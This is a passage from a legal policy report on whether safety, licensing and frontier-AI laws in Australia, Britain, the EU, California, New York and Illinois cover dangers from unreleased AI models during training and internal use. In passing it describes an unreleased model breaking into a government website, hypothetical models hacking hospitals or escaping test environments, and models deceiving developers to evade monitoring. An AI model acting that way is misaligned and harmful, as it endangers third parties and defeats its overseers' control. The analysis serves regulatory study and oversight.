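One can identify a gap in the law by comparing what the law covers with an aim it already has. Bennett Moses explains that a rule covers too little only in relation to some goal. If a town bans vehicles from its park to keep the park quiet, a noisy hovercar flying just above the grass escapes the ban and defeats its purpose. One can call this a gap without holding any view about hovercars in general. Similarly, a country that licenses laboratories to handle dangerous pathogens has already decided to prevent accidental mass death before it happens. If an AI developer could create a comparable danger with no comparable check, the law falls short of the country's own aim.

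This reply works only if the aim is fairly specific. Nearly all safety law aims to protect life, so if that aim were enough, almost any danger would count as a gap. Aims can also conflict or change. During the Industrial Revolution, American courts made it harder for injured people to sue, possibly to protect young industries. They later made it easier again for people injured by defective products. Anyone alleging a gap should therefore name the statute or duty that shows the aim, and explain why the AI risk resembles the risks it already covers.

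Even then, a gap may not be worth closing. A new rule could do more harm than good, or Dickinson could be right that it would mostly help established companies. Kolt proposes that governments give extra weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. That is sensible for risks of this size, but the proposal does not specify how much weight to add.

### Three hard cases

The Medicare portal incident has to be considered in parts. If no law required OpenAI to monitor its training runs, no rule applied to its failure to notice the intrusion. If the company was also free to delay telling Services Australia, the agency could not know about the intrusion. If the cyber security rules that Kind had in mind already imposed these duties, the problem was weak enforcement or unclear law. It is also unclear whether the model's access was unauthorised, and a prosecutor might find that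 the offence required an intention nobody had. The government's own delay in passing on the news was poor administration rather than a gap in the law.

Suppose a statute exempts scientific research, and a company relies on the exemption while its internal model designs a more powerful successor. Whether the law has a gap here depends on what legislators had in mind when they wrote the exemption. Kaminski (2023), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, argues that changes in technology and its use can alter the setting lawmakers imagined, upset the balance they struck and undermine a rule's goals. If the legislators pictured a university group with a small experimental model, their reasons may not extend to a company running thousands of agents, and the law probably has a gap. If they considered such companies and exempted them anyway, the exemption is a deliberate choice,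 even if an unwise one.

Training a dangerous model overseas is harder to classify, because a gap is a risk that the law *could* address, and national law can address only part of this one. If the Australian government learns that a developer is training such a model in California, it can't order the developer to stop, and no Australian statute can send inspectors into the data centre without American consent. Only an agreement between governments could remove that limit on national law. Australia could still make safe training a condition of selling in its market, and if it hasn't, that is a gap in its own law. The condition would give it some hold over developers with Australian customers, but almost none over those without them.

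## Existing laws on products, uses and dangerous activities

A company that makes weedkiller has to obey at least two kinds of safety law. Product safety law covers the bottles it sells, and workplace safety law covers its factory, even if it never sells a bottle. Both long predate frontier models, but neither has a general exception for AI.

Whether product law applies mostly depends on a sale or on the maker's intended purpose. Laws on dangerous activities are a more promising place to look for rules on risks that don't depend on how an AI is used, because they apply as soon as the work starts. However, much of this law concerns germs, chemicals and machinery.

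### Laws that begin with a sale or a purpose

The Australian Consumer Law counts computer software as goods. It guarantees that goods are safe only when a business supplies them to a consumer. Supplying goods means selling, exchanging, leasing or hiring them out, and supplying a service means providing it to somebody. A developer that trains a model and runs it only for its own engineers does neither, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

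The product safety rules go a little further. A minister can ban a dangerous product, which prohibits businesses from making it or keeping it for trade as well as selling it. But this power covers only consumer goods, meaning the kind of goods people are likely to use at home. It does not cover an internal model with its refusals removed, running on thousands of chips.

Tying product law to supply makes sense for most products, because a sale is usually what first exposes the public to the danger. Before it is sold, a faulty toaster threatens few people other than the engineers testing it. But an AI model that can reach other people's computers from inside the laboratory can endanger the public before it is supplied to anyone.

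In 2024, Australia's Treasury reviewed how consumer law applies to AI. The review had the usual limits, covering goods and services that involve a consumer dealing directly with an AI system "when made available to consumers", such as smart speakers and tutoring apps (Webb 2024, *Australia's AI regulatory landscape*). In a submission summarised in *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, the policy group Good Ancestors argued that an AI accident could do far more damage than an ordinary consumer product, and that AI should meet safety expectations like those in aviation. The group is right about the scale, but a stricter standard for consumer goods affects an unreleased model only indirectly, by giving a developer that plans a release some reason to be careful earlier.

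Medical device law depends on both supply and purpose. Under Australia's Therapeutic Goods Act 1989, software is a medical device if the person under whose name it is or will be supplied intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing disease. Labels, instructions, advertising and technical documents are the evidence of that purpose. A cancer-screening program can therefore be a medical device before its first sale. A general-purpose model in training may be just as good at reading scans, but it has no label and nobody has declared a medical purpose for it.

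The Australian Department of Health's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) found gaps in this area, notably for health products outside the therapeutic goods rules. It suggested that economy-wide safeguards with "pre-market and post-market requirements" might help. But a pre-market requirement is normally a condition of putting a product on the market, so it would not usually apply to a company that develops a model without releasing it.

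Britain's machinery rules worked in a similar way. Regulations from 1992, which the Court of Appeal discussed in *R v EGS Ltd* (2009), barred manufacturers and other responsible persons from supplying machinery that did not meet the essential safety requirements. EU machinery law also covers a machine that a company puts into service in its own factory. That is closer to internal deployment, but "putting into service" means using a machine for its intended purpose for the first time. This happens after the machine has been developed, so the law does not cover a training run.

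Aviation law applies before an aircraft is sold. A manufacturer needs permission to fly a prototype, because the danger to people on the ground begins with the first flight. This makes aviation law a better precedent for testing AI than consumer law. But it applies to aircraft and to the equipment and services that support flight, so it would cover a frontier model only if someone used the model in one of these.

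### Products for use at work

Product duties in workplace safety law come closer to covering unreleased models. Under sections 22 and 23 of Australia's *Work Health and Safety Act 2011*, a business that designs or manufactures "plant" must make it safe, so far as is reasonably practicable, and carry out any testing this requires. The duties apply if the plant is for use at a workplace or if somebody could reasonably be expected to use it at one. They apply even if the plant is never sold, and the workplace can be the manufacturer's own.

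Plant includes equipment, tools and anything connected to them, but it is unclear whether an AI model counts. In a ministerial answer republished by the website Parallel Parliament, the British government said that an equivalent duty, in section 6 of its own workplace safety statute, applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software. If Australian courts took the same view, a developer building a coding agent for its own engineers would have to test it for safety even if it never released the agent.

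The duties in sections 22 and 23 protect people who use, store or work on the plant, and others at or near a workplace whom it might affect. They also focus on use for the purpose the designer intended and on other activities the designer could reasonably foresee. These limits suit a machine such as an unguarded saw better than an AI agent, which can reach a computer on another continent.

### The British duty to protect the public

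Workplace safety law also contains a much broader duty. Section 3 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to run its business so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, people it does not employ are "not thereby exposed to risks to their health or safety". The duty is not limited to products or to a list of dangerous activities.

In *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, sets out three conditions for the duty to apply: there must be an employer or self-employed person, a risk to somebody else's health or safety, and a connection between that risk and the way the business operates. Section 3 does not cover an unpleasant factory smell that has no effect on health.

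The main case on what counts as exposure is *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993). Two cooling towers at one of the museum's buildings contained the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. Nobody had caught the disease, and the museum argued that the prosecution had not shown any actual risk to the public. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, interpreting "risk" as a possibility of danger. It reasoned that the museum's narrower interpretation would make the duty much harder to enforce.

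The same hazard caused an outbreak of legionnaires' disease in 2002, when bacteria spread from cooling towers at a council-run building in Barrow-in-Furness. The council pleaded guilty under section 3, as a later Court of Appeal judgment records. The museum had broken the same law, although its case had no victims. An offence of this kind is very useful against rare catastrophes because a regulator can prosecute before a disaster happens.

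A breach of section 3 is also easier to prosecute than most crimes. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords held that the prosecution need only prove that the employer failed to achieve the result the law requires. The employer must then prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

*R v EGS Ltd* concerned a nine-year-old boy who leaned through a gap beside some electric gates, pressed the button that opened them, and was crushed to death. The trial judge dismissed the charge against the firm that had installed the gates' electrical parts, ruling that the risk was not foreseeable. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, holding that the prosecution had to prove only that the firm had exposed people to a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful. It did not have to prove that the risk was foreseeable or that the firm had caused the accident.

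The courts later retreated a little. Veal's *Controlled risks* describes a 2011 judgment on two fatal accidents, one in a sweet factory and the other beside a busy road. The Court of Appeal held that foreseeability is relevant both to whether a material risk exists and to which precautions are reasonable. But it added that employers have a duty "to think deliberately about things which are not obvious". An AI developer could hardly object to that duty, since its safety researchers already look for dangers that are not obvious.

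### The Australian version

Australia's equivalent, section 19(2) of the Work Health and Safety Act, requires a business to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its work does not put other people's health and safety at risk. The federal Act mainly binds government bodies, but most states and territories have passed matching statutes that bind companies. Victoria has its own, older statute.

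As in Britain, the offence does not require an injury. A business commits the least serious offence if it fails in its duty. The penalty is higher if the failure exposes somebody to a risk of death or serious injury, and higher again if the business was also negligent or reckless. An individual convicted of the most serious offence can go to prison for up to 15 years. The prosecution does not have to prove intention or carelessness for the two lesser offences, so a business can be convicted even when there was neither.

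A New South Wales court has interpreted "other persons" broadly. A repairer returned a horse truck with too little oil in the hydraulic system that held up its tailgate, and the tailgate later fell on an employee of the truck's owner and killed him. The repairer argued that section 19(2) protects only people at the repairer's own workplace. Stevens Vuaran Lawyers report in *Health (and safety) is other people* that the court disagreed, because the section contains no limit of place or time. The court did, however, limit the duty to people in proximity to the risk.

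This was a preliminary ruling by a trial court, so it carries limited authority. According to an AI-generated case summary, LEAP Legal Software's *Safe Work NSW v Wagga Motors Pty Ltd*, the prosecution still had to prove that the repairer's conduct was a substantial cause of the worker's exposure to the risk. The summary adds that distance in place or time could count against this in another case.

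### Applying the duty to a training run

The case that workplace safety law already covers AI development is stronger than it might seem. Suppose a developer is training a model in Sydney, and the developer's own tests show that the model can break into hospital networks and shut down equipment. The developer still runs further training tasks with live internet access and little monitoring.

| What section 19(2) requires | The Sydney developer |
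|---|---|
| A business or undertaking | Yes. It would count even if it made no profit. |
| Work carried out as part of the business | Yes. A model is not a "worker", but the engineers who set up and run the training are. |
| Other persons | Probably. Patients in a hospital the model could reach are arguably in proximity to the risk. |
| Health and safety at risk | Yes, if the prosecution can show that an attack was a real possibility. |
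| A precaution that was reasonably practicable | Probably. The developer could have cut off internet access or watched the run more closely. |

Section 18, which defines "reasonably practicable", also helps the prosecution. It covers what a business knows, and ought to know, about a danger. A developer that has published warnings about losing control of its models, as Anthropic has, could not easily plead ignorance. It also could not say that no precautions existed if its own safety policy described them.

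Under the same section, a court weighs how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. If a training run had a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, the expected loss would be 100 lives. The court also considers whether the cost of reducing the risk is "grossly disproportionate to the risk", and the cost of monitoring a training run would seem small compared with an expected loss of 100 lives.

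The Act also requires company officers to take reasonable steps to understand the hazards of the business and to make sure it has the resources and procedures to deal with them. A chief executive who never asked for the results of the hacking tests would risk personal prosecution.

### What the developer could answer

The developer's best argument would be that the danger was too speculative. In *R v Porter*, a small boy fell from steps in a school playground and later died, and the Court of Appeal quashed the headmaster's conviction. According to a note by 9 St John Street Chambers, a set of barristers that had a member in the case, the risk must be "real rather than hypothetical or fanciful". An injury usually shows that there was a risk, but under *Chargot* a case is also harder to prove when nobody has been hurt, because the prosecution must identify the particular risk and prove how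 the business created it.

In the Science Museum case, the evidence of risk was a known bacterium in the water, and scientists already understood how it spread disease. A test showing that a model can break into a hospital's network is similar evidence, because it ties a particular model to a particular harm. No comparable test can show whether a model will one day escape its developer's control. A jury that heard experts disagree as widely as METR and Mowshowitz do might well acquit.

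The distance between the developer and the harm is also a problem. If thieves steal a model's weights and someone uses them a year later to design a pathogen, the developer will say that the criminals put people at risk. The prosecution could reply that a business that leaves explosives in an unlocked shed creates a danger even if somebody else has to set them off. The court in the New South Wales case was also reassured that the duty was not owed to the whole world. A catastrophe could threaten everybody, so a judge would have to decide whether everybody can be in proximity to a risk. The ruling's logic suggests that they can, but judges may hesitate to extend a law about truck repairs that far.

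The developer could then argue that it had done everything reasonably practicable, because nobody has a reliable method for making a highly capable model safe. Not training the model would remove the danger, but a court would be reluctant to call abandoning a whole industry a reasonable precaution. It is easier to fault a developer for failing to do something that other developers do, so the defence is stronger if the whole industry is careless. The defence would be harder to make in Britain, where an employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more, than in Australia, where the prosecution must prove that it could have.

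The duty under the Australian Act protects physical and psychological health, so it does not cover lost money or stolen secrets as such. The Medicare portal incident would probably have fallen outside it even if OpenAI had been training the model in Sydney, because the intrusion into a statistics website does not seem to have endangered anyone's health.

Section 19(2) probably applies to a developer that knowingly runs a dangerous model with poor containment, and lawyers who say that AI development is unregulated overlook this. The duty is much less certain to cover the theft of model weights, and least certain to cover loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development, where a specific risk is hardest to prove.

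### Who would enforce it

The effect of a broad duty depends on how the regulator enforces it. HSE describes the scope of section 3 as "very broad" and has a policy to guide enforcing authorities on when to use it. In a statement on AI, HSE accepts that the 1974 Act applies whatever the technology. It expects businesses to assess the risks, including cyber security threats, when their use of AI affects workplace safety. HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) dates the statement to January 2026.

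Most of the statement, however, is about ordinary businesses using AI. HSE sees its job as regulating AI in workplaces, in the design and supply of workplace machinery, and wherever else it affects HSE's role of protecting "people and places". The last category is broad enough to cover a frontier developer, but none of the projects HSE lists for 2026/27 is about training frontier models. They include crop-spraying equipment that recognises its targets and research on how relying on AI affects people's thinking in hazardous industries.

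If section 3 does cover such training, the problem is weak enforcement rather than a gap in the law, and HSE could begin to enforce it by hiring specialists. However, the general duty does not require a developer to tell anybody before it starts a dangerous training run, and more staff would not change that.

HSE's Australian counterparts would not necessarily hear about it if an AI agent escaped from its test environment. A business covered by the Work Health and Safety Act must notify the regulator immediately of a death, a serious injury or a "dangerous incident". The dangerous incidents listed in the Act are physical events such as leaks, explosions, electric shocks and the collapse of a structure, and do not include an agent's escape. Regulations can add other events to the list, so a government could fix this without a new Act, at least for incidents that put health or safety at serious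 and immediate risk.

### Gene technology

Under Australia's *Gene Technology Act 2000*, by contrast, nobody may "deal with" a genetically modified organism (GMO) without a licence unless the work is in a category the law permits without one. Prosecutors do not have to show that the work put anybody at risk, because doing it without permission is itself the offence.

Dealing with a GMO includes experimenting with it, making it, growing it, transporting it, disposing of it, and possessing it in the course of any of these. *Determining a 'Dealing' in relation to GMO research*, the University of New England's guidance for its researchers, calls the term "deliberately broad". An equivalent definition for AI would cover nearly everything that matters before release, whatever the model was for. Training a model would count as making it, a hacking test as an experiment, and holding the weights for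 further work as possession.

The Act also distinguishes contained work from intentional release into the environment, and regulates both. In the version in force until October 2024, the Gene Technology Regulator had to prepare a risk assessment and a risk management plan before licensing even contained work. The Regulator could issue a licence only if satisfied that the risks were manageable and the applicant was suitable. Licensing a release had further requirements, including a public comment period of at least 30 days, or 50 if the Regulator thought the risk might be significant. Low-risk work had a lighter procedure, and some of it needed no licence.

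This arrangement deals with uncertainty better than the workplace duty does. Under section 19(2), a prosecutor must prove a real risk, whereas a gene technology applicant must satisfy the Regulator to get a licence. The gene technology Act also contains a precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

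The Act does not cover AI because it defines an "organism" as a biological entity that is viable or can reproduce or transfer genetic material. An AI model is not a biological entity, even if it can copy itself. Regulations can declare "anything" to be a GMO, but an attempt to declare a frontier model one would almost certainly fail, since the Act's purpose is to manage the risks of gene technology. If somebody used an AI model to design a modified virus and then made the virus in a laboratory, the laboratory would need a licence, but the model's developer would not.

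An equivalent law for AI would be harder to run. The Gene Technology Regulator can certify a laboratory by its degree of physical confinement because biologists know a good deal about how organisms escape from buildings. Nobody can yet certify with similar confidence that a computer system will contain a model much better at hacking than the system's designers. A regulator required to be satisfied of this might refuse every application for the most capable models, or approve them on weak evidence.

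A licensing law can also cover too much. CropLife Australia (2026), which represents companies that sell pesticides and genetically modified crops, complained in a submission on new regulations that the rules could cover low-risk genome editing. It wants an explicit exclusion for organisms that contain no new DNA and could have come from conventional breeding. CropLife has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but genome editing has made it less clear what a law passed in 2000 covers. AI methods change much faster than plant breeding, so a definition of dangerous models based on training compute could soon include harmless ones and miss dangerous ones.

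### Nuclear sites and major hazard facilities

Nuclear law also requires permission before dangerous work begins. Under Britain's Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a reactor on a site without a licence, even if the reactor is only for research. Australian federal law goes further for one use of the technology by barring regulators from approving nuclear power plants.

Nuclear law does not cover AI training, because it applies to reactors, nuclear fuel and other things defined by their physical nature. If a data centre had its own reactor, the operator would need a licence for the reactor, but nuclear law would not restrict which models it trained with the electricity.

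The rules for major hazard facilities are a closer comparison. These facilities are sites, such as refineries and chemical stores, where one accident could kill many people nearby. Australia's model safety regulations list hazardous chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. A site that holds more than the threshold generally needs a licence. To get one, the operator must submit a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that it has identified what could go wrong and can control it. Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 are similar, and HSE mentions them alongside section 3 as protecting people outside the workforce.

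A frontier developer could fit several parts of this description. It runs an identifiable site, a single failure there might harm a great many people outside it, and it knows more about the hazard than any inspector. Training compute could serve as the threshold quantity. But the list contains only chemicals, so it does not cover AI models. The "major incidents" that the operator must prevent are also physical, such as fires, explosions and toxic releases.

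Adding AI models to the list would not be enough, because the amount of computing power used in training is a poorer measure of danger than the amount of chlorine at a plant. Engineers can calculate roughly how far the bigger cloud from twice as much chlorine will drift. Doubling training compute usually makes a model more capable, but nobody can calculate how much more dangerous it will be, and better training methods can produce the same abilities with less compute. An AI developer would also have only its own tests and a few recent incidents to support its safety case, while a chemical company can use decades of accident records.

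A safety case could still be worth requiring. The developer would have to explain in writing, before starting a training run, why it thought the run was safe, and an inspector could reject a bad explanation without knowing how to write a good one. The Work Health and Safety Act could allow this, because regulations made under it can require a licence for a class of workplace, plant or work, and proceeding without one is then an offence. Whether a government could properly use that power for AI training is untested. It would have a stronger basis for addressing dangers to people's health than the wider social effects of AI.

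Major-hazard law reduces AI risk in one indirect way. The operator of a chemical plant has to control the ways the plant could fail, which now include an attack on its control systems by a person or an AI model. HSE has studied the safe use of AI in such plants, with support from Britain's AI Security Institute. That work may give safety inspectors some of the expertise they lack, but it covers AI that helps to run a chemical plant, and a model in training poses different problems.

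## How frontier AI laws treat models that are not released

Licensing laws for germs, chemicals and reactors do not cover frontier models because each defines its subject as something physical. A few newer laws explicitly cover the models. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

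A hypothetical company based in San Francisco, with smaller offices in New York and Dublin, earns several billion dollars a year from models it sells in America and Europe. It is now training a much better model that it plans to keep for its own engineers. These laws already apply to the models it sells, but it is harder to tell whether they apply to the new one and, if so, from what day.

### Measuring training compute

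Legislators wanted to identify the most powerful models before anyone had tested them, so they used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Engineers usually estimate the total by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and the number of training tokens (pieces of text, typically a little shorter than a word). They use six because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the computer works out how to adjust that parameter.

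Suppose the San Francisco company's model has 1 trillion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the American states' is 10^26. At a steady pace, the model passes the first about 8% of the way through training and the second at about 83%. In a 90-day run, that means day 8 and day 75. (Many frontier models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case only those count in the sum.)

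The thresholds have different legal effects. Above 10^25 operations, EU law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer can try to persuade the European Commission otherwise, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. In the three states, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, and developers cannot contest it in this way. California and New York expressly count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for initial training.

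A developer can easily count its own compute, but outsiders can't easily check the figure. A small model trained to imitate a large one can also pick up many of its skills with far less compute. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered some of these smaller models, but the final law does not. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers' models might one day need a law too. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise them every year on whether to change the law's definition of a frontier model. The department must aim for a test that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

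### The EU's rules while a model is in training

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is roughly the trained weights, while a system is a model plus whatever makes it usable, such as an interface, tools and access to data. Under Article 2, the Act applies to a company that places a model or a system on the EU market. It also applies to one "putting into service" a system, but the article does not mention putting a model into service.

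Placing a model or system on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, either to whoever will operate it, for first use, or "for own use in the Union". A company that is still training its model has done neither. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo reads this exclusion as covering the period before any deployment, internal or external, but thinks it unclear exactly which activities qualify.

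The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, meant to check that the system complies with the Act. An agent that strays out of a hacking test during training and reaches a stranger's network does not fit this definition, because it is not being tried for its intended purpose or checked for compliance.

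Article 52 seems to apply earlier. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the compute threshold or it becomes known that the model will. Recital 112 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before an EU law's articles) explains that developers plan training runs and reserve computers well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. The San Francisco company's plan calls for twelve times the EU threshold. If Article 52 applies, the company should notify the Commission soon after settling the plan, and no later than about day 22.

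The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act excludes any model used for research, development or prototyping before it goes on the market. A company can therefore argue that its half-trained model is not yet a general-purpose model in law, so it has nothing to notify the Commission about. A broad reading of the exclusion would make early notification almost pointless. A sensible compromise is to require early notification only from companies that plan to release their models in the EU. But then the Commission would get early warning mainly of models it would have heard about anyway.

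### Internal deployment in the EU

The argument that Pistillo finds more persuasive for applying the EU AI Act to unreleased models depends on Recital 97. Under the recital, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model should count as placed on the market, and the rules for models then apply. For example, if a company's engineers in Dublin begin using a newly trained model as a coding agent, the company has connected the model to tools, which makes it part of a system, and has supplied that system to its staff for the company's own use in the EU. A model can do little useful work without tools and permissions, so this argument would cover most internal deployment in the EU.

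A more ambitious argument is that using a model internally counts as placing it on the market. The Commission's guidelines support this, since their examples of models placed on the market include a model used for "internal processes". Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the ordinary meaning of the phrase, and notes that it would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

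The company could also keep the system on its computers in California. Article 2 covers anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority, which could include the Dublin office logging in remotely. It also covers foreign developers if people in the EU use a system's output. On Pistillo's reading, this could apply if an agent in San Francisco did AI research and the company sent the results to Dublin, which would make the Act's scope very broad. But both provisions apply to systems, and the Act's heaviest duties on systems depend on what people use them for. Its duties on models are much more relevant to the risks in this report.

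The developer's best reply also comes from Recital 97, in an exception that Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties on models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to supplying a product or service to others, as long as nobody's rights are affected. This would not cover using the model to sort job applications, which affects the applicants' rights, or arguably to write code for the next commercial model, which could be essential to a product. A laboratory with no products, whose model only does mathematics for its own staff, would have a good case for the exception.

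However, the recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The San Francisco model is well above the threshold at which systemic risk is presumed, so the exception probably helps makers of weaker models more than frontier developers. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it, so the outcome still depends on Article 2, which is unclear about models used only inside a company.

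Pistillo also points out that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would still apply to a company's less capable internal systems but exempt the ones most likely to be dangerous. This supports reading the Act to cover them, although legislatures sometimes pass laws with odd results. The case for coverage looks fairly good where a company's staff in the EU use the system, and weak where the company keeps both the system and its output outside the EU.

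### When internal work counts as scientific research

The company might claim the exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6) on the grounds that its engineers use the model only for research. Pistillo interprets the exemption as covering only models built specifically for science and used for nothing else, so a general-purpose model that also drafts contracts would not qualify. Recital 25 supports this reading because it keeps other systems used in research within the Act and treats "product-oriented" research separately.

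The Act does not define either kind of research, so Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which makes a similar distinction. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, the AI exemption would cover small models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour, and studies of how a model's internal calculations work. It would not cover a system for making the company's next training run more efficient.

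Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is large but plainly scientific, and EU data protection law treats technological development and privately funded research as scientific. Purpose is no clearer a test than size. An internal system might discover a new way for machines to learn, which is science by most definitions, and the company might base its next product on that discovery a month later.

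### Duties over a model's whole life

Once the Act covers a model, the developer's duties also cover the period before its release. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, protect them against theft, report serious incidents and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from development. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply, applies to the "entire model lifecycle". Signatories may continue developing a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

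This is the closest EU law comes to requiring a safety decision during training. But Kwon and Casper note that signatories write their own criteria for what is acceptable. The duty also depends on whether the Act covers the model, which may depend on a release that has not happened yet. Suppose two companies train identical models, and one intends to release its model in Europe next year while the other never will. The first has to manage the risks during training, but the second may not have to, even though the training is equally dangerous.

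Regulators would also learn much less about the second model. The Code requires a detailed Model Report, with test results and a description of the model's abilities, when a developer places a model on the market. If the developer never releases the model, Kwon and Casper expect European officials to see mainly reports of any serious incidents and the developer's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms.

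In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendments to the Act it proposed in November 2025, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems, would not have changed the definitions of "placing on the market" and "putting into service". In May 2026, Pistillo still considered it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment.

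### California's SB 53

California's law deals with internal use directly. The text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one arising from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must be more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

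- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition works well for risks that do not depend on how a model is used, because it includes the danger of training a model and storing its weights. Faster AI research is not on the list, so it counts only to the extent that it makes a listed incident more likely.

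SB 53 defines "deploy" much more narrowly. It means making a model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The San Francisco company is therefore not deploying its model when its engineers use it. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model, so the company never has to publish one if it only uses the model internally.

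Other duties begin earlier. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP, and a "large" frontier developer if its revenue was also over $500 million in the previous year. The company could argue that the duties do not apply to its model until day 75, when training passes 10^26 FLOP, because the act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that amount. A court would probably reject this argument, since the definition of a frontier developer refers to starting to train a frontier model, and courts must interpret the act liberally to serve its purposes.

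A large frontier developer must by law publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights from thieves and its own staff, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law sets no minimum safety standard for the framework.

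The framework must also cover how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The act doesn't define "extensively", which Kwon and Casper point out could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how many other systems it connects to or how far the company relies on it. Thousands of agents writing most of the company's code would presumably count and thirty engineers trying a model for a week presumably wouldn't, but many cases in between are unclear. The word appears only in this item, and the other duties on internal use apply however small the use is, so Kwon and Casper somewhat overstate its role when they treat it as the threshold for those duties.

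The most regular of those duties is to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. The act does not define "internal use" either. Since the definition of catastrophic risk lists development, storage and use separately, a company could argue that the summary need not cover dangers from a training run or stored weights. The Medicare portal incident occurred during training and evaluation, so on that reading a company could have left it out even if it had been far more serious.

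### What counts as an incident

SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The narrow definition of an incident makes these deadlines less useful. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If spies copied the San Francisco company's weights, the company would not have to report it under SB 53 until somebody was hurt.

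A model deceiving its developer can count as an incident even if no one is injured. The deception must be a way around the developer's controls or monitoring, and it must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. This is a good early warning to ask for, although the company has to notice the deception and decide that it shows a materially higher risk.

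California's law for frontier developers would almost certainly not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion, in which an unreleased model broke into a foreign government's website. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was deceiving the company.

Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer. The law defines such a developer as one with annual revenue of more than $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. The law gives no official the power to stop a training run.

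The whistleblower protections may help more, because the employees they cover may be the only people outside management who know that something is wrong with an unreleased model. A developer cannot punish employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

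### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became much more like California's law before it was due to take effect. The June 2025 version would have banned a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such ban. It copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk, deployment and critical safety incident almost word for word, and also leaves "extensively" undefined.

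Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, whose definition of catastrophic risk also includes development and storage. A developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, among other subjects (summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, 2026). Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits start a year after the rest of the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives the reporting rules.

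| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
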